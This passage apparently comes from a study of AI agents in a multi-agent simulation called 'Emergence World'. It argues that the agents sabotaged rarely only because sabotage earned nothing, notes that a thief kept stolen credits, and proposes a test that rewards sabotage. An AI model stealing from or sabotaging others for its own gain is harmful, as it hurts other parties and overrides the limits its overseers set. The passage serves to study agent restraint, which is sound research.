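The near absence of sabotage does not show that these models are peaceful, because sabotage used up an agent's turn and earned it nothing. A thief in Emergence World, by contrast, kept the credits it stole. An agent acting only to increase its own energy had no reason to sabotage anyone while there were other questions to answer. A better test of restraint would give the saboteur the reward its rival lost.
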